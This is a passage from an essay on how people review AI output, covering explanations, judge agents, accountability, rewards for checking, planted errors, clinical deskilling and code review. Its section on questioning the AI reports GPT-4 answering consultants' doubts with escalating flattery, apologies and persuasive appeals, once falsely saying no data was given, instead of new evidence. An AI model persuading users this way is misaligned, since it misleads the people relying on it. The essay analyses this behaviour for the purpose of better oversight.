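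Adding explanations to AI output, another popular remedy, tends to make people accept more of it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources and noticeable inconsistencies reduce reliance on wrong ones. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to verify, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

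Some explanations do make checking easier. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to use and saved people effort. The checking inequality predicts this, because such explanations lower c, the effort a check takes. For example, a route drawn on a maze takes seconds to check, while three fluent paragraphs about a diagnosis may take longer to check than the diagnosis itself.

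Welzel and Vincent also built a writing tool that shows people how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. The four students who tried it became more aware of what they had reused. But a resemblance score doesn't measure accuracy, and copying a correct paragraph does no harm, so the score would be a poor way for a firm to find careless reviewers.

### Questioning the AI about its answer

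Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports a study of what happened when 72 BCG consultants questioned GPT-4 about answers they doubted. The consultants were using it to choose a brand for investment, as in the main BCG experiment. Kellogg, Randazzo and colleagues analysed all 4,339 of their prompts.

When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and arguments in its favour. If they persisted, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further challenges, the replies used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. One reply included an apology for the confusion and a statement that the consultant didn't seem to have provided any financial data.

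The study shows that a long and apparently thorough exchange can leave a consultant with no new evidence. It does not show how much harm this did, because Walsh does not report how many consultants changed their minds and the study had no comparison group of consultants who checked in some other way. Consultants may also have pushed harder because the replies were already insistent, so it is hard to say how far the challenges caused the escalation.

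Standing by an answer is a fault only when the answer is wrong, so asking a model whether it is sure helps a reviewer only to the extent that the model changes its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and that when a user asks whether it is sure, it keeps 90% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. An answer it keeps still has a 19% chance of being wrong, so the reviewer has learned almost nothing. The reviewer would learn just as little from a model that changes its answer whenever anyone objects.

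The study tested GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so it doesn't show how often current models defend a wrong answer or abandon a right one. An employer can find out by taking 100 of a model's past answers, half of them wrong, challenging each in the same words and counting how often the model changes its answer. It should repeat the test when the model changes.

Walsh passes on the advice to check facts outside the chat but reports no test of it. The reasoning is sound, because the same model may repeat the mistake the user is trying to find, even in a new conversation. In the main BCG experiment, the consultants could have checked the AI's answer by rereading the interview notes they already had, which contained the details that pointed to the right brand.

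A consultant can still use the chat to search for evidence, for example by asking which lines of the interviews count against the recommendation and then reading those lines in the original. This gives the consultant evidence to judge, whereas asking "Are you sure?" tends to produce more argument. The consultant would also need to skim the rest of the notes, since the model might leave out an important line.

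### Using a second AI as the checker

Kellogg and colleagues also recommend "judge agents", AI systems that criticise the output of other AI systems. A judge agent does not get bored and can read everything, but its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the system it reviews.

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 contain an error. A second system flags 80% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the correct ones, so it misses 20 wrong drafts. Now suppose 60 of the 100 errors come from a false assumption common to both systems, and the second system flags only 10% of those drafts, the same rate as for correct ones. If it still flags 80% of the other 40, it misses 62 wrong drafts in total.

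The reviewer's reaction could cancel out the remaining benefit. Suppose that without flags the reviewer finds half of the 100 errors, so 50 get through. With flags, the reviewer catches all 38 flagged errors but reads the other drafts less carefully and finds only a fifth of the 62 errors there. About 50 errors still get through, so the flags have saved reading time but haven't stopped any more errors.

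Agreement between systems can also make a wrong answer more persuasive, as it did for the teams in *AI, Take the Wheel*.

The second Lahore trial also tested AI checking AI, since three models rated the advice. The result is encouraging, but the trial may have made the checking unusually easy. One of the three models was GPT-5.1, which had also generated ChatGPT's advice. Researchers then deliberately added the errors, so GPT-5.1 could detect them because they didn't fit its usual output. It might rate its own mistakes highly. In addition, the trial's main result is the doctors' scores, which do not show how often the traffic light was right.

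An employer considering a second system should therefore test it on mistakes the first one made in real work, and count how many of those mistakes and how many correct outputs it flags. The second count is needed because a system that flags everything would catch every error without being useful. Planted errors are a poor substitute for real ones in this test, although they may be useful for training people.

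Two systems can also make the same error because they lack the same information. If neither could see the medication list, both would probably approve the reply about ibuprofen, even if different companies had built them. Giving the second system access to the list would help more than buying a third system. An ordinary program that compares each drug named in a draft with the patient's prescriptions might work even better, because it would not depend on a language model's judgement.

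### When a procedure is worth its cost

The procedures most likely to help reviewers tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones are those that give new evidence about a particular output, such as a link to a source or a flag that is usually right. Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer also gives them evidence, because a difference between the two answers is a sign that one of them is wrong. An extra click or a general warning adds no evidence about a particular output. It may slow people down or make them use the AI less, but any improvement depends on what they do with the extra time.

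Of these procedures, cognitive forcing has the clearest evidence that it helps people tell correct AI output from incorrect output. That evidence comes from lay people choosing ingredients. Flags may work better, but the published results do not yet show how flags affect people's acceptance of correct output.

Better discrimination between right and wrong AI output does not guarantee better work overall. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing leads to more correct decisions only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, forcing would prevent about 10 mistakes per 1,000 decisions and cause almost 50, so it would be worthwhile only where a missed error does about five times as much harm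 as a rejected right answer. The 5-point loss is uncertain and could be close to zero, in which case the main drawback of forcing would be the time it takes.

This is a reason to use such procedures selectively. A clinic could ask doctors for their own answer before they see a draft about medicines, because a missed error can put someone in hospital, and let them read drafts about appointment times without this step.

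## Experiments on accountability and rewards for scrutiny

A doctor who must answer "yes", "no" or "need to check" before seeing a draft can still click whichever button is quickest, so review procedures depend on reviewers wanting to get the answer right. Employers can encourage this by holding reviewers accountable for their decisions or by paying them for good ones. The checking inequality implies that either should lead to more checking, because both make a missed error worse for the reviewer. In experiments, people often do check more when they gain from it, but the effect of accountability depends heavily on what they are accountable for.

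### Answering for accuracy, speed or method

*Accountability* is the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to someone who can reward or penalise them. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested which forms of it reduce automation bias. Students worked on a simulated flight with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Groups that had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors, but groups that had to answer for other things, such as their speed, did not.

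The task helps explain the difference. Skitka's *Automation* describes the group's 1999 experiment with a similar aid, in which students had to steer and report their position as well as watch the gauges. Checking a gauge before responding takes a moment, which is worthwhile for someone accountable for accuracy but a loss for someone accountable for speed. In the checking inequality, accountability for accuracy raises L, the loss from a missed error, while accountability for speed raises c, the cost of a check.

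The students in that experiment underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time, yet they still followed most of its wrong recommendations. Lowering their estimate further might have changed little, because they already had grounds to check the aid. They may have lacked an incentive to check, which accountability for accuracy provides.

Many employers unintentionally hold staff accountable for speed. A clinic may tell its doctors to read every draft carefully but also send them a monthly table of average reply times. The doctors will probably notice that the clinic sends no similar table of wrong replies.

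Accountability had less effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulator, with no significant effect. Pilots who later said they had felt more accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation had double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this does not show that making pilots feel accountable would reduce errors. The experiment was also small, and because pilots are already responsible for passengers' lives at work, it may have done little to make them feel more accountable.

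Psychologists also distinguish outcome accountability, where people answer for the result of a decision, from process accountability, where they answer for how they reached it. A clinic uses outcome accountability if it investigates a doctor's replies only when a patient comes to harm, and process accountability if it picks some replies at random and asks how the doctor checked them.

When errors are rare, outcomes are an unreliable measure of how carefully someone checks. If 2% of draft replies are wrong, a doctor who sends 50 of them unread has a 36% chance of sending no errors, and even a wrong reply may do no harm. A careful doctor can also miss an error that nobody could have spotted. Asking doctors how they checked the drafts avoids rewarding luck, but it may teach them to produce evidence of checks they didn't do.

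### Payment and feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether rewards make people more critical of an AI chatbot. Participants solved short reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

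Participants could consult the chatbot, which the researchers had set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer without scrutiny *cognitive surrender*, and measure it by how often people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers.

Their third experiment had 450 online participants. About half earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The others got neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone also solved one puzzle without the chatbot.

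| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| d′ | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Correct without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

The top three rows cover only puzzles for which people consulted the chatbot. The d′ values, calculated from the two rows above them, show a large improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones. People with the bonus and feedback rejected more of the wrong answers and slightly fewer of the right ones, so they did not just become more inclined to reject any answer. When they rejected a wrong answer, they then found the right one nearly nine times out of ten.

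People offered the bonus still followed more than half of the AI's wrong answers. In some cases they may have agreed with the AI rather than deferring to it, since more than a third of them got the puzzle they did without AI wrong.

The bonus and feedback improved people's own problem-solving as well as how they treated the AI. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points on the puzzle without AI, compared with 15 on puzzles where the AI was wrong. Participants seem to have thought harder about every puzzle, and anyone who had solved one could see when the chatbot's answer was wrong. In the group without rewards, accuracy was about 12 points lower with wrong advice than without AI. The gap was about 19 points in the group with rewards, which had higher accuracy when working without AI.

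Shaw and Nave did not test the bonus and the feedback separately, so either could have produced most of the improvement. Employers need to know which, because they can easily pay a bonus but often can't give immediate feedback. For example, nobody can tell a consultant whether her market forecast is right as soon as she submits it. An experiment with two more groups, one with only the bonus and one with only the feedback, would show which matters more, at least for puzzles.

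Feedback was also unusually informative in this experiment because the chatbot was wrong so often. Shaw and Nave report that it was wrong about half the time in the first experiment, whose design the later ones largely copied. Participants who followed the chatbot blindly would soon have seen "incorrect" on their screens. The visual search experiments suggest that the same feedback might make people more lenient if the AI were rarely wrong.

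Another of their experiments, with 485 people, gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy fell from 52% to 39% on puzzles where the chatbot was available. The time limit did not clearly increase the share of wrong chatbot answers that people followed, which was already above 70%. But among people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, the share who replaced it with the right one fell by about 12 points, to 6%. Some people under the time limit rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but then got the puzzle wrong themselves. Employees who are paid for accuracy but given tight deadlines may therefore doubt an AI's wrong answers without correcting them.

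### Paid recruiters with better and worse AI

A bonus for accuracy doesn't guarantee effort if the AI is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and asked each to screen 44 applications for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested each person's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew which candidates deserved an interview.

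He assigned recruiters at random to work without AI or with one of three systems, which were right about 75%, about 85% and 100% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their system was. They screened four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each one whether they had been right, and then screened 32 without feedback. All could earn up to $20 on top of their hourly fee, depending on their accuracy.

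Recruiters with the 75% system spent longer on each application than those with the 85% system and opened more of the candidate's details, although this second difference was less certain. They also followed the AI less often. This fits the checking inequality, since a check is less likely to find an error when errors are rarer. The bonus did not prevent lower effort with the 85% system, but the bonus was small. If it rose evenly with each correct decision, each was worth about 60 cents, so a closer look that raised the chance of being right by ten percentage points would add about 6 cents on average.

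The effect on accuracy is less clear. Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the weaker AI were more accurate than those with the better one, but the difference was statistically significant only on a measure that gave more credit for correct decisions when recruiters were more confident in them. On the plain count of right and wrong decisions, the difference could be due to chance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates the plain accuracy figures from the published regression results.

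| | AI alone | Recruiter with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | about 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | about 85% | 74.4% |

On these figures, recruiters with the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have under-relied on it, overruling at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, and more if they also fixed some of its mistakes. Recruiters with the weaker AI worked harder, but they overruled about as many correct recommendations as incorrect ones. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

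Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the weaker AI but worse with the better and perfect systems. Dell'Acqua attributes this to their tendency to think for themselves whichever system they had. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, experience seems to have helped radiologists tell right suggestions from wrong ones, perhaps because they could see signs of cancer in the image, whereas a CV contains few signs of how well somebody does mathematics.

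Dell'Acqua also offers a mathematical model of why a better AI might lead to worse decisions. A person sees the AI's signal and works out the probability that the candidate is good. If that probability is close to 0 or 1, the person follows the AI. Otherwise, they make the effort to investigate. A more precise AI produces more of these near-certain signals, so the person investigates less. In the model, investigating always leads to the right decision. Decisions are therefore perfect with a useless AI, because people investigate every case, and also with a perfect AI, even though people investigate none. Any AI in between leads to some errors.

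The assumption about investigation is a deliberate simplification, but it affects what an employer should do. Recruiters who worked without AI were right only 72% of the time, so keeping them attentive could not achieve much. Most of the BCG consultants could solve their business case without AI, so their attention was worth paying for.

As AI systems improve, employers should expect paid reviewers to check less, and on many tasks they will be right to. Buying a worse system to keep people alert makes little sense if the better system alone outperforms both the person alone and the two together. Reviewers are worth their cost where they have information the AI lacks, such as what a candidate said in an interview or what is on a patient's medication list. A reward for scrutiny should direct their attention to that information.

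### When the employer stands behind the tool

The descriptions of the two AI systems that the recruiters read, which Collins quotes, differed in wording as well as in stated accuracy. The better AI had performed "very well", made "a few mistakes" and left the company "very pleased" with the candidates it had picked. The weaker one had performed "well", made "some" mistakes and left the company "pleased". Collins suspects that the percentages made no difference but that some of these words may have. If he is right, the recruiters with the better AI relaxed partly because their client had praised it more warmly.

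That would make the experiment an accidental test of whether people check less when an organisation vouches for its AI. Blanchard and colleagues looked for direct evidence on this by reviewing research on what they call organisation-backed AI advisers, such as customer service chatbots, medical assistants and workplace tools for looking up company knowledge. They found that few studies examine these advisers in real settings, and that nobody has yet established whether backing makes people less sceptical or less likely to verify an answer than they would be with an ordinary search or another source.

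Blanchard and colleagues note, from research on deception, that people trying to finish a task seldom stop to ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. They also point out that organisations that post a disclaimer beside a tool often promote the same tool as reliable or already vetted, which invites people to treat its output as already checked. An employee told at the launch event that the firm's experts have tested the new assistant could reasonably lower their estimate of its error rate.

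Backing may also change who expects to take the blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Employees may similarly hope that their firm will take the blame for errors from a tool it told them to use. If they expect that, L falls and they have less reason to check. Professionals can't count on this protection, since courts have sanctioned lawyers personally for filing invented citations.

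Before launching a new AI assistant, a firm could test the effect of telling staff that its risk team has approved it. Half of the staff would get the assistant with that message, and the other half would get it with a plain description. Both groups would see the same mix of right answers and planted errors. The firm should measure doubt, checking and reliance separately, as Blanchard and colleagues recommend.

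If approving a tool makes staff check its output less, the firm could specify what it has approved instead of just calling the tool "approved". For example, it could tell lawyers, "You may enter client data into this tool, but we have not tested its legal citations." Hiding the approval would be a poor remedy, because staff need to know which tools are safe for confidential data.

### Auditors whose checks find nothing

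Auditors had a duty of scepticism long before AI. Their standards require them to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically, and firms teach this from the first year. Supervisors can still discourage scepticism by how they treat auditors whose checks find nothing.

Suppose Anna and Ben work on audits of different companies. Each notices that sales jumped in the last week of December, which can be a sign that a company has recorded next year's sales early. Each spends ten extra hours on the shipping records and goes over budget. Anna finds that her client booked £400,000 of sales too soon, while Ben finds that the jump came from a genuine large order by a large customer.

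In experiments, Joseph Brazel and colleagues found that supervisors mark down auditors whose justified extra checking does not turn up a misstatement. Psychologists use the term *outcome effect* for judging the quality of a decision by a result that the decision-maker could not have known. Two auditors who had the same reason to check and did the same work deserve the same assessment, whether or not they find a misstatement.

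An invented example shows how this discourages checks that the firm should want. Suppose such a jump in sales points to a real misstatement one time in ten, the ten hours cost the firm £1,000, and finding a misstatement saves it £50,000. The firm gains £4,000 on average from the check. The auditor gets a bonus worth £1,000 for finding a misstatement and a poorer review that costs £200 for finding nothing, and so loses £80 on average.

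Auditor's average gain = 0.1 × £1,000 − 0.9 × £200 = −£80

An auditor who thinks only about money will accept the client's explanation and finish on time. If supervisors stopped marking down people like Ben, the same check would be worth £100 to the auditor on average, with no increase in the bonus.

Raising the bonus instead becomes less practical as errors become rarer. If one check in ten finds an error, the reward for finding it has to be more than 9 times the penalty for a fruitless check, and if one in 50 does, more than 49 times. Someone reviewing the output of a very good AI system is in Ben's position nearly all the time.

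Firms might therefore reward auditors for sound checks even when they find nothing. Brazel and other colleagues later studied whether rewards encourage scepticism and concluded that it depends. One possible difficulty is that auditors work for several supervisors, so praise from one for a fruitless check may not help much if the next complains about the overrun. A reward will probably do more when auditors expect the whole firm to judge checks in the same way.

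Supervisors could also judge the reasons for a check before they learn its result. Ben might write two lines about the jump in sales and the records he wants to see, and his supervisor might rate his reasoning before the records arrive. That would keep the result from influencing the initial rating, although a supervisor who has to explain the overrun to a partner may still be tempted to revise the rating later.

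Much of this applies to people who review AI output. Their checks usually find nothing, and managers see the time spent more easily than the errors avoided. But the comparison with auditing is weaker in other ways. Ben made a single decision to spend ten hours following up a visible warning sign, and his work left a file behind. A doctor makes dozens of small checks a day, each lasting seconds, and no manager will assess them one by one. The checks are more likely to count against the doctor by reducing the number of messages finished. An AI draft may also contain no warning sign like the jump in sales, so rewarding people for following up suspicions would not help catch errors that look like good work.

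Employers who use AI have an advantage over audit firms because they can plant errors in a reviewer's queue and check whether the reviewer finds them. An audit firm can't plant misstatements in a client's accounts.

### What to reward

The simplest scheme pays people for each error they catch, but it can do more harm than having no scheme. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 AI outputs, of which 10 are wrong. Each missed error costs the firm £400, and each needless rejection costs it £40. The table compares a bonus of £10 per caught error with one that also deducts £1 for each needless rejection.

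| The reviewer | Errors caught, of 10 | Right outputs rejected, of 190 | Loss to the firm | Bonus for catches only | Bonus with deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | £4,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Judges each output | 6 | 10 | £2,000 | £60 | £50 |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 190 | £7,600 | £100 | −£90 |

If reviewers are paid only for catching errors, the largest bonus goes to the reviewer who does the most damage. The deduction for needless rejections corrects this because it is a tenth of the bonus for a catch, just as a needless rejection loses the firm a tenth as much as a missed error. A reviewer who wants to earn as much as possible will then reject any output with more than about a 9% chance of being wrong, which is also the best cut-off for the firm. In practice nobody would deduct £90 from a doctor's salary, but a manager can use the same ratio in a performance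 review.

To apply such a rule, the firm has to know which outputs were right. It can mix planted errors with outputs that experts have verified, or have a second person examine a random sample in depth. The sample needs to include outputs that the reviewer rejected, because otherwise the firm would miss needless rejections.

The bonus also has to be worth the reviewer's time. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each of the 200 outputs works for nearly seven hours, and £50 is poor pay for that if the reviewer has to make up the time in the evening. Setting aside working hours for checking may do more than a bonus, because it gives reviewers time for every check, including the many that find nothing. A reward can also be too easy to earn to encourage a second look, as the bonus recognition at BCG probably was.

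Paying for the process instead protects people like Ben but encourages box-ticking. If a clinic rewards doctors for opening the medication list, some will open it and close it without reading it. A manager who wants to reward the process could read a small random sample of checks closely each month and ask what the reviewer looked at, why, and what would have changed the decision. The sample has to be small because this takes longer than counting clicks.

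Penalties for missed errors can put reviewers in the double bind that Woods described. A doctor who cannot open the system that holds the medication list can most safely avoid a penalty by rejecting every draft that mentions a drug, and patients will wait longer for answers that were mostly right.

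## Observations of reviewers at work: airport screening, medicine and software

People tend to miss things that are rare, and so few passengers carry a gun or a bomb that an airport security officer could look at X-ray images for years without seeing one. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that adds pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons to the images of some passengers' bags. After the screener decides whether the bag is safe, the software reveals the fictitious weapon, so the screener learns at once whether they spotted it.

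The airport records each screener's *hit rate*, the share of fictitious weapons they catch. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require a threat image projection system. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to take extra training and pass a test before returning to work.

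In a study at a European airport, screeners caught 88% of the planted fictitious weapons on average. The study had no group that worked without planted weapons, so it does not show that planting them makes screeners better. Some benefit is plausible, because planting makes weapons less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never receive. But in the laboratory, bursts of frequent targets with feedback also increased false alarms.

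A hit rate leaves out false alarms, so a screener who stops 20% of harmless bags can score as well as one who stops 5%. An airport could easily get a good estimate of each screener's false-alarm rate by measuring what share of the bags without a fictitious weapon they stop, since almost all of those bags are harmless.

Screeners can also recognise some of the weapons as fictitious. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from the airport's own machines, and the ratings imply that about 34% of such images look unrealistic. Some had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object. Others showed a weapon where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Weapons among loose items in a tray looked unrealistic in 65% of cases, compared with 8% for weapons in a bag.

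Screeners who learn to look for these flaws will catch more fictitious weapons without getting any better at finding real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overstates how many real weapons screeners would catch. But the flaws explain only a small part of the 88% average, because even if screeners caught every unrealistic weapon, they must have caught about 82% of the others. A bigger uncertainty is whether the "realistic" images resemble real attacks, which the screeners have hardly ever seen. The hit rate is more useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more fictitious weapons also do better in a certification test.

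### Planting errors in AI drafts

An employer who wants to copy this system has to solve a safety problem that airports don't have. A fictitious bomb exists only on the screen, so nothing happens if a screener misses it. But if a clinic adds bad advice about ibuprofen to a draft and the doctor misses it, a patient on warfarin might follow the advice.

The software therefore has to hold back every draft with a planted error, whatever the doctor does. When the doctor clicks "send", the software should show the error, the line in the medication list that would have revealed it, and the original draft. The clinic also has to keep the planted text out of the patient's record, where a nurse or another AI system might act on it.

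Using whole test cases would be safer. Some airport systems show a complete image of a bag containing a weapon, which technicians have put together in advance and can check for flaws. This works only where screeners cannot see the real bag. A clinic could take an old message, change the personal details, and put it in the queue with a faulty draft reply. No patient would be waiting for the reply, so a software failure would be much less dangerous. A doctor might notice an unfamiliar patient in a small practice, but probably not in a large clinic.

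The AI system's own past mistakes are probably the best errors to plant. Someone who inserts errors by hand may leave clues, such as a change in style, and reviewers could learn to spot the clues instead of the errors. But a collection of known mistakes leaves out those that nobody noticed. To find some of these, the employer would need experts to closely examine a random sample of approved drafts.

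Employers should be slow to use the results in appraisals. Suppose a doctor reviews 40 drafts a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, or about 16 in four weeks. A doctor who catches 80% of planted errors in the long run still has about a one-in-five chance of catching 11 or fewer of the 16, a hit rate below 70%. A year's results would be more reliable if all the doctors had faced errors of similar difficulty. At the airport, screeners missed some fictitious weapons far more often than others.

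The clinic should also count the correct drafts that doctors reject, since doctors who know about the planted errors may become suspicious of everything.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Catching an error, planted or real, also takes skill, and people may lose that skill once an AI system does the work for them. Some of the best-known evidence comes from a study of colonoscopies in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen.

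Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

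| | Before, without AI | After, without AI | After, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share that found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a true fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Doctors who find fewer growths without AI would presumably also miss more of the growths that the AI fails to mark, and so make more omission errors, but the study did not measure this.

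The study cannot show that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of centres without AI in the same months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have had less time or been more tired. They may not have been busier overall, since the extra examinations could have replaced screening examinations. But the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways not reflected in their age and sex.

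The results with AI are another reason for caution, because even with its help, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier. The difference could be due to chance, to the later patients having fewer adenomas, or to a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest. Some of that fall may be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at the same rate as before, but these were too rare for a reliable comparison.

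Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, argue that doctors may shift attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. In reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as generating hypotheses that rigorous trials should now test.

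A later Norwegian study found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted those in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
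|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases, after adjustment for patient differences where these mattered. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but showed no clear sign of having learned anything lasting from it. The study cannot rule out a modest loss or gain, partly because some of these doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

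Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A temporary change in habits could therefore explain both results. People who review AI drafts use AI all the time, so they are more like the Polish doctors.

The remedy also depends on whether doctors have lost a habit or a skill. If they have only become less attentive, a reminder that the AI is off and that they must search the whole bowel themselves might be enough, but if they have lost the ability to recognise growths, they need practice. A hospital could find out which it is by giving a random half of its doctors this reminder before examinations without AI.

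### How clinicians correct AI-written notes

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders analysed clinicians' changes to drafts from 200 consultations. The most common changes concerned orders such as tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and descriptions of diagnoses (25.9%). Changes to terminology (11.6%) and style (7.2%) were less common.

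This is mildly encouraging, because it shows that clinicians did more than tidy up the prose. But clinicians changed only what they noticed, so text they left alone may be correct or may contain an error they missed. Many of the changes were not corrections, since clinicians also added specialist details and shortened or reorganised the text. The percentages are therefore not error rates, and they don't show how many errors clinicians missed. Counting those would require comparing the final notes with recordings of the consultations.

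Asking clinicians to rate the drafts has the same weakness, because an error that the doctor did not notice would not appear in the ratings. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of them. They looked for wrongly included material, omissions, invented content and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. An employer could still use such a form to monitor errors cheaply and see which are dangerous.

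Some errors are much easier to notice than others. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a cardiology clinic's account of its AI scribe, gives examples of both. The scribe once turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into "plantenzorg", which is Dutch for plant care. Hardly any doctor would let that through. Another draft advised a patient who had talked about having had cancer to continue chemotherapy, though the cardiologist had not given that advice. The clinic caught both errors, but a tired doctor could easily miss the second because it is a normal sentence in a medical note.

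AHRQ also notes that doctors who use AI scribes may remember less about their patients, because people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. A doctor who approves the day's notes in the evening has little except memory to check them against. Approving each note straight after the consultation would help, if the clinic leaves time for it.

### Twice as much code to review

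In software companies, a developer who wants to change the code usually submits a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before the change becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a company that pressed its developers to use AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

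Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
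| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages do not show how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number that reviewers commented on rose from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may, like Ben the auditor, have looked closely and found nothing wrong. But if reviewers had examined the extra pull requests as closely as the earlier ones, they would probably have found more to comment on. The figures suggest that they had a fixed amount of time for close reading and spent it on a shrinking share of the work.

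Lack of time seems a better explanation than excessive trust in AI. By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. He and colleagues compared these with other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was in place, AI-written pull requests were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to a decision. The labelled pull requests weren't a random sample, so they may have been harder to review, but there is no sign that reviewers approved them with little scrutiny because an AI had written them.

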